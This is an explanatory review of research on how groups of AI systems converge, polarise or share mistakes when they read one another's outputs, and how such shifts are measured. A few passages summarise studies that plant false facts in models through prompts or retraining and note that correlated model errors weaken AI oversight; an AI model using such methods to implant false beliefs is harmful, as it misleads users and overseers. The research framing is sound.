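# How groups of AI systems form shared beliefs when they read one another's outputs

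## What does it mean for a group of AI systems to form a belief?

AI systems now read a good deal of text that other AI systems wrote. Software agents exchange messages while they work on a shared task, assistants search a web that is partly machine-written, and developers train new models on data that includes the output of older ones. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the AI-generated share of posts on the question-and-answer site Quora rose from 2% in 2022 to 39% by late 2024. Systems that read one another can drift towards the same answer, split into groups that disagree, or settle on a shared mistake.

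A *group* is several AI systems, or several running copies of one model, at least some of which receive others' outputs. The group's belief on a question is only the spread of answers its members give. The group forms a belief when exchange among its members moves that spread away from the *independent baseline*, which is the spread of answers the same systems give when they see none of one another's outputs.

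### Models, agents and copies

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. In training, the program repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and after each error it adjusts its *weights*, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. The *prompt* is the text the model receives before it starts writing, such as a question and any instructions, documents and earlier conversation. An *agent* is a language model set up to carry out a task in steps, usually with standing instructions, some memory and tools such as web search.

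Copies of one model can reach different conclusions from the same prompt, even though they share the same weights. The program usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two runs can differ at an early word and then reason toward different answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured this effect in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They had two models write five separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then repeatedly asked for a probability from the end of each line. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which line of reasoning the copy had written.

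Developers also make copies differ on purpose. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) gave each of 32 agents its own persona. For political statements, the persona was a profile of a person's demographics, politics and personality. For mathematics problems, it was the worked solution to some other problem. Copies will also diverge if they have different memories or are given different documents.

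Take all of this away and the differences vanish. In one condition Savcisens and colleagues ran 48 copies of one model with the same role and the same message, and read the answer probabilities directly instead of drawing a token at random. Every copy started with exactly the same belief. That group was in complete agreement before anyone had read anything, which is why agreement on its own is no evidence of influence. (Models from different developers also start out more alike than one might guess, because they share much of their training.)

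### What counts as a belief

A single system's *belief* is the answer, position or probability it gives to a stated question under stated conditions. Experimenters measure it in different ways. Savcisens and colleagues ask whether a medical statement is correct, incorrect or neither, and record the probability the model puts on each option. El and colleagues ask for a vote five times and average the results. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, ask for a stated view, then watch what the system does when a task forces a choice. They reason that an assistant that picks a vegan restaurant has taken a kind of position on veganism. In their tests, stated views and behavior often shifted together, though not always by the same amount.

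Whether "belief" is the right word here is partly an empirical question, which Smolin and Wilder tested. They took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments) and gave a model 16 different prompts about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. If the model behaves as though it holds one degree of belief per case, a single number inferred from some of its responses should predict the rest. For the most capable models it did, with scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95 on an index where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability provided over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions shifted with the framing; many of them needed a higher probability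 to act when the same choice was presented as a bet. Many experiments on groups use small models because they are cheap to run by the thousand, so "belief" describes the models in those experiments less well than it describes the strongest systems.

This definition does not refer to inner states. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models lack even implicit beliefs about what words mean, because of how they learn and process text. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Predicting what a group will answer does not require settling that dispute.

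The operational definition has a more practical gap, though. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the mathematical models, that studies of human opinion distinguish what people hold privately from what they express. Something loosely similar turns up in language models. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The middle step is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. Three scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong capital. As the agent began its second answer, the researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens to decode its internal activity into words.

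In agents that had switched to the wrong answer, the original middle step still appeared among the top 100 candidate words more often than an unrelated control did. The gap was 85 percentage points in one model, 22 and 24 in two others, and only 3 in a fourth. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's own earlier answer so that it could not read the middle step from it, the gap was between 25 and 43 points in all four models. They call this a represented premise, not a belief. Their caution is justified, because artificially strengthening the premise brought back the original answer in only two of the models. Still, a count of stated answers can overstate how thoroughly a group has been converted.

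### New answers and new weights

When an AI system changes its answer during a conversation, its weights stay the same. The change depends on the text in the conversation, so a fresh copy without that text starts from the old answer. Training the system to give the new answer changes its weights, and every later copy inherits the change.

Changes in a model's stated views within a conversation can be large, but they tend not to hold up when the model is challenged. Geng and colleagues measured a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated views on moral and safety questions after ten rounds of debate, and a 27.2% shift in Grok 4's views on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in a Llama model, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. One method put the claim in the prompt, as persuasively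 as possible. Another trained the model further on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true. Both got the model to use the false fact in related tasks. But when told to reason from first principles, or faced with a second model arguing the other side, the prompted model often dropped the claim, while the retrained model mostly kept it unless it was absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

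In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that when an ordinary model goes along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always names the prompt as its source, which is another mark of the difference. Training can make a model treat a prompted fact as its own knowledge instead. After they trained a small model on documents about ten thousand false facts, each document paired with its fact in the prompt, the rate at which the model did this with a new prompted fact rose from 9% to 86% on simple questions.

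### The four channels

A *channel* is a route by which one system's output reaches another. Four channels matter, and they work at very different speeds. The time scales below are rough.

| Channel | Everyday example | What changes in the reader | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | A personal assistant agent and a restaurant's booking agent negotiate a table | The answer in the current conversation | Seconds to minutes |
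| Public counts of choices | A coding agent picks the software package with the most downloads, many of them by other agents | The current choice, which then adds to the count | Minutes to days |
| Retrieved text | An assistant answers a travel question from a web page that another system wrote | The current answer | Hours to months |
| Training data | A developer trains a new model on web pages that include older models' articles | The weights, and so the starting point of every copy | Months to years |

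The channels differ in content as well as speed. In the experiments of El and colleagues, each message contains a position and one supporting reason, which the receiver can at least in principle check. In those of Savcisens and colleagues, each agent sees no reasons, only its neighbours' role labels and how many of them agree, disagree or are unsure. The count is informative if the neighbours judged separately, but much less so if they copied other agents.

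Retrieved text usually reaches a system through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search step fetches documents and the model uses them to answer. The system may be unable to tell whether five pages that agree come from five sources or from one model run five times. Text can also pass from one channel to another, for instance when an agent's answer becomes a web page that is then used as training data.

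### Agreement is not accuracy

People who discuss these effects often run together four outcomes that can come apart.

*Consensus* is a state in which nearly all members hold the same position. This definition is ambiguous when members can abstain. Starnini and colleagues compare a population split 85% to 15% between two sides with one in which 80% are neutral and 10% are on each side. The first has the larger majority, but the second has less distance between its members, and there is no single definition for judging which is closer to consensus.

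*Polarisation* is a state in which members hold strong positions and divide into opposing camps. *Net opinion* (written m) is the share of members holding one side minus the share holding the other. It can be near zero both in a polarised group and in one whose members barely lean either way, so polarisation can't be identified from this average alone. El and colleagues call the second state indifference and distinguish it from polarisation by *conviction*, which is how strongly members hold their positions, whichever side they take.

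*Homogenisation* is a fall in the variety of answers, ideas or claims across a group. It can happen without consensus, as when a group stays evenly split but each half ends up repeating a single argument. It can also go unnoticed when a group agrees. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports that agents lose facts as they discuss, and may reach a coherent shared conclusion after the evidence for it has weakened.

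*Accuracy* is how often the answers are right, so it applies only to questions that have a right answer. It does not apply to "mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy", one of the statements El and colleagues used, although a group can still agree or split on it.

A small invented example shows how far agreement and accuracy can separate. Ask ten systems which city lies further north, Rome or New York. The answer is Rome, by about one degree of latitude, but New York's colder winters make the wrong answer tempting. Suppose four systems get it right alone. Each then sees the count of answers, and in each round two of those in the minority go over to the majority. Counting Rome as the positive side:

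| | Rome | New York | Size of largest camp | Share correct | Net opinion m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 6 | 60% | 40% | −0.2 |
| After one round | 2 | 8 | 80% | 20% | −0.6 |
| After two rounds | 0 | 10 | 100% | 0% | −1.0 |

All ten systems now agree on the wrong answer. The majority answer is "New York" in every row, so a user who relies on it gets the same answer throughout. But the user has lost a warning, because a 6–4 split gives the user a reason to check the answer, while a 10–0 result suggests there is no need. If six systems had started with Rome, the same rule would have made all ten right, and the column for the largest camp would look the same.

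Experiments have found that discussion can lead groups to wrong answers or to right ones. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied teams of three agents and varied how the prompts described their relations to one another. As these relations became more positive, the share of initially disputed questions that ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer rose from 11.2% to 32.0%. But El and colleagues found that, in all four models they compared, groups discussing mathematics problems switched from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse.

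### When outputs return as inputs

Influence on an AI system can go one way, with no feedback to its source. When Grok 4 reads a political book and its answers shift, the book does not change. Geng and colleagues also had one system spend ten rounds trying to persuade another. The listener's position might change, but the persuader's was assigned in advance and did not change in response.

In a *feedback loop*, the group's output must also come back to the group as input. In the set-up of El and colleagues, which runs for eight rounds, each agent's message becomes part of what its neighbours read in the next round, so a change in one agent can alter its neighbours and, through them, affect that agent again. The output need not return to the system that produced it. An agent that downloads a package once raises the download count that the next agent sees, even if it never checks the count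 again, and a retired model may have written some of its successor's training data.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) indicates how much the exchange itself can add to agreement. Among groups that disagreed at the outset, roughly 94–99% were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% when reflection replaced debate.

AI systems that read one another's outputs in a loop do not always reach agreement, and the same group can agree on different answers in different runs. El and colleagues ran each of their groups four times with the same personas, question and network of contacts, so that only the random draw of tokens differed. The four runs often followed different patterns. For example, one run might keep its initial majority while another overturned it. A single run is therefore weak evidence of what a group will come to believe, and the researchers judged their predictions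 against the distribution of outcomes over many runs.

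## How similar are AI systems' answers before they read one another?

AI systems often give very similar answers before they read one another's. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 short prompts, nearly all of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The models came from more than twenty developers and ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. Each model answered each prompt eight times, in a fresh conversation each time, without seeing any other model's answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees they named, and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. When told only to "Pick a word", the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

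People also name oak when asked for a tree, but much less often than models do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh had figures from an older survey in which American students listed examples of each category. On average, the most common answer accounted for 36% of the students' first answers and 69% of the models' answers. For trees, the figures were 31% and 95%. The comparison is loose because the students wrote long lists and the models gave one word. The students were also a narrow sample, all undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader sample would probably widen the gap.

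Word frequency explains little of this agreement. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers, while "carrot" made up 92%. If the models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged 12% of the total instead of 63%. Answers other than the most popular one also tend to match. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers that were not ketchup.

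### Longer answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same effect in free text. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. The main comparison covered 25 models. To score similarity they used embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The highest possible score is 1. Responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while random pairs of responses scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

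Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how high two responses with different ideas would score. A metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief still share a language, a topic and a rough length. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured this using the original team's shared responses from 43 models. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a median score of 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported between models. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level that the original study treated as a sign of convergence.

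Some convergence remains after the correction. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the best-known example, the claim that metaphors for time formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. In the responses they re-examined, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, so the models still appear to vary little.

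Their sharpest complaint is that the original study had no human comparison. They tried to collect one themselves and dropped it because they suspected that a majority of the submissions were machine-written. Parikh's exact matching of single words avoids the embedding problem and does include a human comparison, but it can't measure essays or arguments. (Parikh also cites work by Wenger and Kenett, who found models' outputs on creativity tests far more alike than people's.)

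The variety within one model's answers bears most directly on groups made of copies of that model. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) prompted 27 models in 200 ways about each of 155 topics, split the responses into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. Their diversity score is the number of equally common claims that would be as diverse as the claims a model actually made. Every model scored below a baseline of ordinary web search results. GPT-5 came closest, with 2,621 against the baseline's 3,110. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Giving models retrieved web pages raised diversity by about 70%, but Wright and colleagues expect that gain to shrink if generated text fills the web.

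They also found that diversity rose over time in most model families. This is compatible with the evidence of convergence between models, because two models can each give a wider range of answers than their predecessors and still share their most common answers and their mistakes.

### Why models agree without contact

Some agreement needs no special explanation, since competent systems will agree on questions whose answer is plain. Beyond that, four causes are likely.

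Developers train their models on much of the same public text. Parikh tested open *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. Given a shortlist of about six popular answers per category, these models already ranked the wider panel's favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

**Post-training** is the stage in which developers turn a base model into an assistant, usually by training it on example answers and then on judgements of which answers are better. In one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the panel's favourite rose from 23% to 54% after training on examples, and later stages barely changed it. The base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 tries, but after that first stage it produced the word in 27 of 198. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions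 at all. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) review the wider literature and find that it most consistently identifies post-training as the main cause of narrower output. They add that some narrowing is intended, because post-training is supposed to remove toxic and inaccurate answers.

Many models are modified versions of the same base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama model that handles images with a related text-only Llama. When both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

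**One another's outputs.** Developers sometimes train a model on text that another model wrote. DeepSeek, for example, trained a version of its V3 chat model on outputs from its own reasoning model, according to release documents that Parikh cites. This is the training-data channel at work, so even an "independent" baseline can contain old influence. (The section on training systems on one another's text follows that process over time.)

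Researchers don't know how much each cause contributes in the leading commercial models. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines and AI-generated text in the training data as possible explanations, but the developers keep the relevant details private.

### Shared mistakes

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions. Raw agreement therefore reflects both shared knowledge and shared errors, and the most relevant studies focus on the errors.

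Kim and colleagues measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. In one collection, with 71 models and four options per question, the rate was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. In the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

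The random baseline tends to overstate dependence, because some wrong options are usually more tempting than others and would attract unrelated systems too. A mistake in the answer key would also make strong models appear to share errors. Still, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models' mistakes overlapped more, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance given two models' accuracies. They grouped 130 models by ability and compared each with models in its group from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models with post-training.

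### What correlation does to a vote

The case for voting rests on a result the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of judges choose between two answers, that each judge is right with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the number of judges grows. With p = 0.7, the majority of 3 judges is right 78% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. If p is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls toward zero as the number of judges grows. With p = 0.4, the majority of 25 judges is right only 15% of the time.

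Independence does most of the work in that result. Let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means that one judge's mistake tells you nothing about another's and 1 means that they always err together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of N judges who are right as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)r).

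For independent judges the last factor is 1. The *effective number* of judges is how many independent ones would produce the same variance:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

With 25 systems and r = 0.4, this is 25 / (1 + 24 × 0.4) = 25 / 10.6, or about 2.4.

| Systems (N) | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 |

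The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many systems join. It measures noise in the vote and does not by itself give the chance that the majority is right. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models that chance by assuming that each system's answer depends on a hidden score, which is partly determined by a factor common to all the systems. If each system is right 70% of the time and the correlation between their hidden scores is 0.4 (a different quantity from r), the majority will be wrong on about 20% of questions even with an unlimited number of voters.

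An error correlation (r) of 0.4 is realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer to each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost exactly the score of the best single model. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

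The models may share errors because some items are hard for everyone. To test this, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which human annotators had disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains only a small part of it. A more serious reservation is that the "right" answer was a majority opinion and the sample deliberately included sentences that people read in different ways, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the effective number stayed between 2.2 and 2.5 on two further sets of items, while human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 across the three sets. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a separate task, five models screening software packages for cryptographic code were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations.

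### What agreement is evidence of

Suppose ten agents from ten developers discuss trees for an hour and all end up naming oak. Most of them would have named oak without the discussion, so their agreement doesn't show that they persuaded one another. Even when the models come from rival companies, researchers have to compare their agreement after a discussion with how often they agree when answering independently. A later section describes designs that separate the effects of interaction from those of shared training.

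Agreement among models is also much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. Suppose a question has two possible answers and there is no prior reason to favour either. If nine independent judges, each right 70% of the time, all give the same answer, the odds that they are right are about 2,000 to 1. With two such judges, the odds are a little over 5 to 1. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, or about 10 to 1. Their unanimity was still informative, since their overall accuracy was only 72%.

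For a second opinion, one dissimilar model is therefore more useful than several similar ones. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. By the formula above, the least correlated pair is equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges, and the most correlated pair to about 1.25.

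## How can a shift in a group's belief be detected and measured?

To show that contact changed a group's answers, a researcher has to estimate what the same systems would have answered without it. Nobody can observe one group both with and without contact, so researchers build a comparison, and the one they choose limits what they can conclude.

### Three experimental designs

The most basic method is to compare the group with agents that chose independently. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted an experiment on human music choices for AI agents. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose and recommended songs from a list of 48 with no information about other agents' choices. Other agents running the same model saw how many recommendations each song had already received. The difference between the two sets of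 recommendations is an estimate of how far the counts moved the group.

The baseline must match the group in everything except contact between agents, which is hard to achieve. Agents in a debate answer the same question several times, and an agent can change its answer on a second look even if no other agent contributes. Some of the divided groups in *Who Convinced Whom?* became unanimous through reflection alone, and a researcher who compared debaters only with their own first answers would have wrongly attributed that agreement to debate. Similarly, Hashemi and colleagues used newly generated songs because a model might have learned in training which existing songs are popular. Even a well-matched baseline only records what a model prefers when alone, and that preference may be wrong.

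Comparing a single group with a baseline doesn't show whether the group would end up in the same place again. *Parallel replicate groups*, which start alike and then develop separately, can test this. Hashemi and colleagues ran eight groups of 720 agents for each way of displaying the counts, all starting with counts at zero. If such groups finish much further apart than independent groups of the same size, small early accidents must have affected the outcome. Replicates alone can't show that contact changed anyone's preference, though, because all eight groups may favour a song that their members liked best from the start.

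In *randomised exposure*, the researcher randomly chooses what each agent sees. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment on people by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in which one arbitrary positive rating led to herding. Because the rating was assigned at random, differences in quality could not explain the herding. Randomisation can also separate two influences that usually occur together. A popular song tends to have both a high count and a place near the top of the list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore displayed the counts but shuffled the list separately for each agent in one condition, and sorted the list by popularity in another. They also suggest listing the least popular songs first, which would set any preference for early positions against any preference for high counts.

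Planting a signal shows how one agent responds to it, but measuring a cascade also requires that later agents see that response. If researchers randomise individual agents within a live group, an agent assigned not to see the signal may still learn of it from a neighbour that did, which shrinks the difference between exposed and unexposed agents. Randomising whole groups avoids this but takes many more agents.

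### Net opinion and conviction

Once there are two sets of answers to compare, the researcher needs a number for the difference. For two-sided questions, El and colleagues score each vote as +1 or −1 and average an agent's five votes to get its opinion, o. For N agents:

net opinion m = (o₁ + o₂ + … + o_N) / N

conviction c = (o₁² + o₂² + … + o_N²) / N

Squaring removes the sign, so a firm yes and a firm no add equally to conviction. Three invented groups of four agents illustrate how the two numbers work together:

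| State | Opinions | m | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Polarisation | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Consensus | 1, 1, 1, 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.84 |

Conviction (c) distinguishes indifference from polarisation, and net opinion (m) distinguishes polarisation from consensus. The variance of the opinions, c − m², is 0.04 for indifference, 1 for polarisation and 0.03 for consensus.

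Conviction depends on how many votes the researcher collects from each agent. Random votes rarely split evenly, and an odd number can't, so an agent that answers at random five times will have a squared opinion of 0.2 on average. If each agent votes only once, every opinion is +1 or −1 and the group's conviction is 1, however unsure its members are. Conviction values from studies with different numbers of votes per agent are therefore not comparable.

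Researchers must also choose the boundaries between the three states. El and colleagues set theirs so that each state was equally common overall within each combination of model and question type. Their data can therefore show how the share of groups "in consensus" changes from round to round, but the total share is uninformative. When they classify whole runs, they treat any net opinion between −0.2 and 0.2 as no majority, since otherwise a small fluctuation around zero would count as a change of sides.

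### Distance from the baseline

Many questions have more than two possible answers. *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) measures how far the observed shares have moved from the baseline shares. If q is an option's share in the baseline and p is its share after contact, then

D = the sum over all options of p × ln(p/q).

For three options:

| Option | Baseline (q) | After contact (p) | p × ln(p/q) |
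|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.376 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.104 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.069 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.203 |

The divergence is about 0.20 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the shares had stayed the same, and it is never negative. Swapping the two columns gives 0.25 nats, so a study has to state which distribution comes first in the calculation. Hashemi and colleagues put the observed shares first, as in the table.

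KL divergence also detects changes that a measure of concentration would miss. Suppose the shares had gone from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. They are as concentrated as before, but a different option leads, and the divergence is 0.27 nats.

If an option was never chosen in the baseline, the formula divides by zero and the result is infinite. To avoid this, Hashemi and colleagues add half a recommendation to every song's count in both distributions before computing the shares. The more common problem is that two samples of independent answers from the same model will differ a little by chance, and since the divergence can't be negative, those differences never average out to zero. A small positive value is evidence of influence only if it exceeds what independent samples of that size usually produce.

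### Differences between replicate groups

*Unpredictability* (U) measures how far apart replicate groups end up. It is the absolute difference in an option's share between two groups, averaged over every pair of groups (28 pairs for eight groups) and then over the options.

Take an invented question with two options, A and B, that independent agents choose equally often. Four groups then exchange views:

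| Outcome | Share choosing A in the four groups | Average KL divergence | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups move the same way | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Groups move in different directions | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

In the second row, two of the six pairs of groups match and four differ by 0.8, so the average difference is 0.53. The groups in both rows have moved equally far from the baseline. The pattern in the first row suggests a consistent pull, such as a bias in the model that exchange amplifies, while the pattern in the second suggests that the outcome depends on chance early on. Anyone who pooled the four groups in the second row would find that 50% chose A, the same as in the baseline, and might conclude that contact had no effect.

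Replicates differ somewhat even without contact, so U needs a baseline too. Hashemi and colleagues randomly split their 1,440 independent agents into two halves of 720, the size of one influenced group, and averaged the difference between the halves over 1,000 such splits. The number of options also limits U. With 48 songs, it can't exceed about 0.04 even if two groups have no recommended song in common, because most songs have a small share in both. To compare models, Hashemi and colleagues also divided each model's U by that model's baseline.

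### The variety of longer answers

Essays and arguments don't come with a fixed list of options. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that needs only a rule for scoring the similarity of two items, usually from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. For n answers, the researcher puts all the pairwise similarities in an n × n table, divides every entry by n and computes the table's *eigenvalues*. These are n numbers, written λ, that add up to 1 and describe how the collection divides along independent lines of difference. Then

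Vendi score = exp(−the sum of λ × ln λ),

where a zero eigenvalue adds nothing.

Four identical answers have one eigenvalue of 1 and three of 0, and score 1. Four wholly distinct answers have four eigenvalues of 0.25 and score 4. For cases in between, *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) shows that if the answers fall into groups that have nothing in common, the nonzero eigenvalues are each group's share of the answers. When three agents give one answer and the fourth gives a completely different one, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is about 1.75. The score is an effective number of answers, much like the effective number of judges in the previous section.

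Average dissimilarity is simpler to compute than the Vendi score, but it levels off as variety grows. When the number of equally common, completely distinct answers goes from two to four to eight, average dissimilarity rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles each time.

The Vendi score can detect homogenisation that net opinion misses. Suppose twenty agents stay split ten to ten throughout a discussion, but they start with twenty unrelated reasons and end with each camp repeating one. Net opinion stays at zero, while the Vendi score of the reasons falls from 20 to 2. Since the score can't exceed the number of answers, comparisons need samples of equal size. Varied answers can also be nonsense, and Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

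*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates variety into the number of kinds of item, how evenly the items are spread over those kinds, and how different the kinds are. If a group of travel agents used to recommend ten cities in ten countries and now recommends ten cities in Italy, only the difference between kinds has fallen. Su and colleagues tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items, changing one property at a time. Differences between kinds were the hardest to detect. Several measures performed better on all three properties than average pairwise distance, the most widely used measure. Since measures can give substantially different scores for the same texts, a reported loss of variety is more convincing when more than one measure shows it.

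In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of organising groups that generate ideas and found that groups with denser communication converged earlier. They attribute the loss of diversity mainly to the structure of the interaction, not to weak models. They needed to compare structures to reach this conclusion, because a low diversity score from one group could equally reflect a model that produces few ideas.

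### Predictable changes of belief

A group can move far from its baseline for good reasons, such as one member finding decisive evidence. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) treats changes in belief as a sign of bad reasons if an observer could have predicted them from the starting belief alone.

Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely and is about to read a perfectly reliable report. The estimate has a 70% chance of rising by 30 percentage points and a 30% chance of falling by 70. It is certain to change, but the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. If the forecaster expected the report to raise the estimate on average, the estimate should already have been higher. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected change is always zero a *martingale*, and the beliefs of an ideal reasoner who updates by Bayes' theorem have this property.

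To test for it, He and colleagues collect many questions and fit a straight line:

change in belief = β₀ + M × starting belief + error.

The slope M is the *Martingale Score*. For example, if a system starts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three questions and finishes at 0.14, 0.5 and 0.86, its beliefs change by −0.06, 0 and +0.06. Each extra 0.1 of starting belief goes with an extra 0.02 of change, so M is 0.2. A positive score indicates *entrenchment*, meaning that the system tends to become surer of whatever it already leaned towards, while a negative score indicates that it tends to retreat from its starting position.

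He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. When a single model reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step on forecasts and 0.103 on contested opinions. Debate between two copies of a model gave less consistent results, and on forecasting questions none of the 18 scores was statistically distinguishable from zero. Forecasts were less accurate when scores were further from zero, which supports the measure, but He and colleagues could not show the same for the conference papers.

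These experiments used one model or two copies, so the score still needs to be tested in larger groups. The formula suggests two difficulties. First, if discussion raised every belief by 0.1, the change would be perfectly predictable, but the slope would be zero and only β₀ would show it. A researcher looking for a political drift should therefore check both the slope and β₀. Second, the slope can be positive even when discussion improves the group's beliefs, because members who start out too hesitant can become more confident as they compare sound arguments.

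Measurement error has the opposite effect. If a starting belief of 0.6 is recorded as 0.7, the recorded change will be 0.1 too low. Such errors create a false association between high starting values and falls, which can hide entrenchment. He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each reasoning step and rate the belief it expressed. Its ratings had correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with those of three other models and two people, so agreement was good but some noise remained.

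### Logs from real platforms

A live platform has no comparison group of the same agents running without contact. Researchers often don't know which model wrote a post, or when an agent's owner switched models or rewrote its instructions. People may also have written or dictated some of the text. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes the social network Moltbook as having no human users in the loop, but researchers can't confirm that from a log of posts alone.

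Measured support for a belief can also shift because the group's membership changes. Suppose 100 agents are evenly divided on a question, and 100 newcomers join, 80 of whom favour one side. Support for that side rises from 50% to 65% although no agent has changed its answer. Following the same agents over time removes this effect. Li and colleagues did so for agents with at least ten posts, comparing the first half of each agent's posts with the second, so their result applies only to agents that posted at least that often.

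A stable average can also be misleading. On a platform with tens of thousands of posts a day, the average post will change little from day to day even if the agents never read one another's posts, because individual differences cancel out. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how similar individual posts were to one another.

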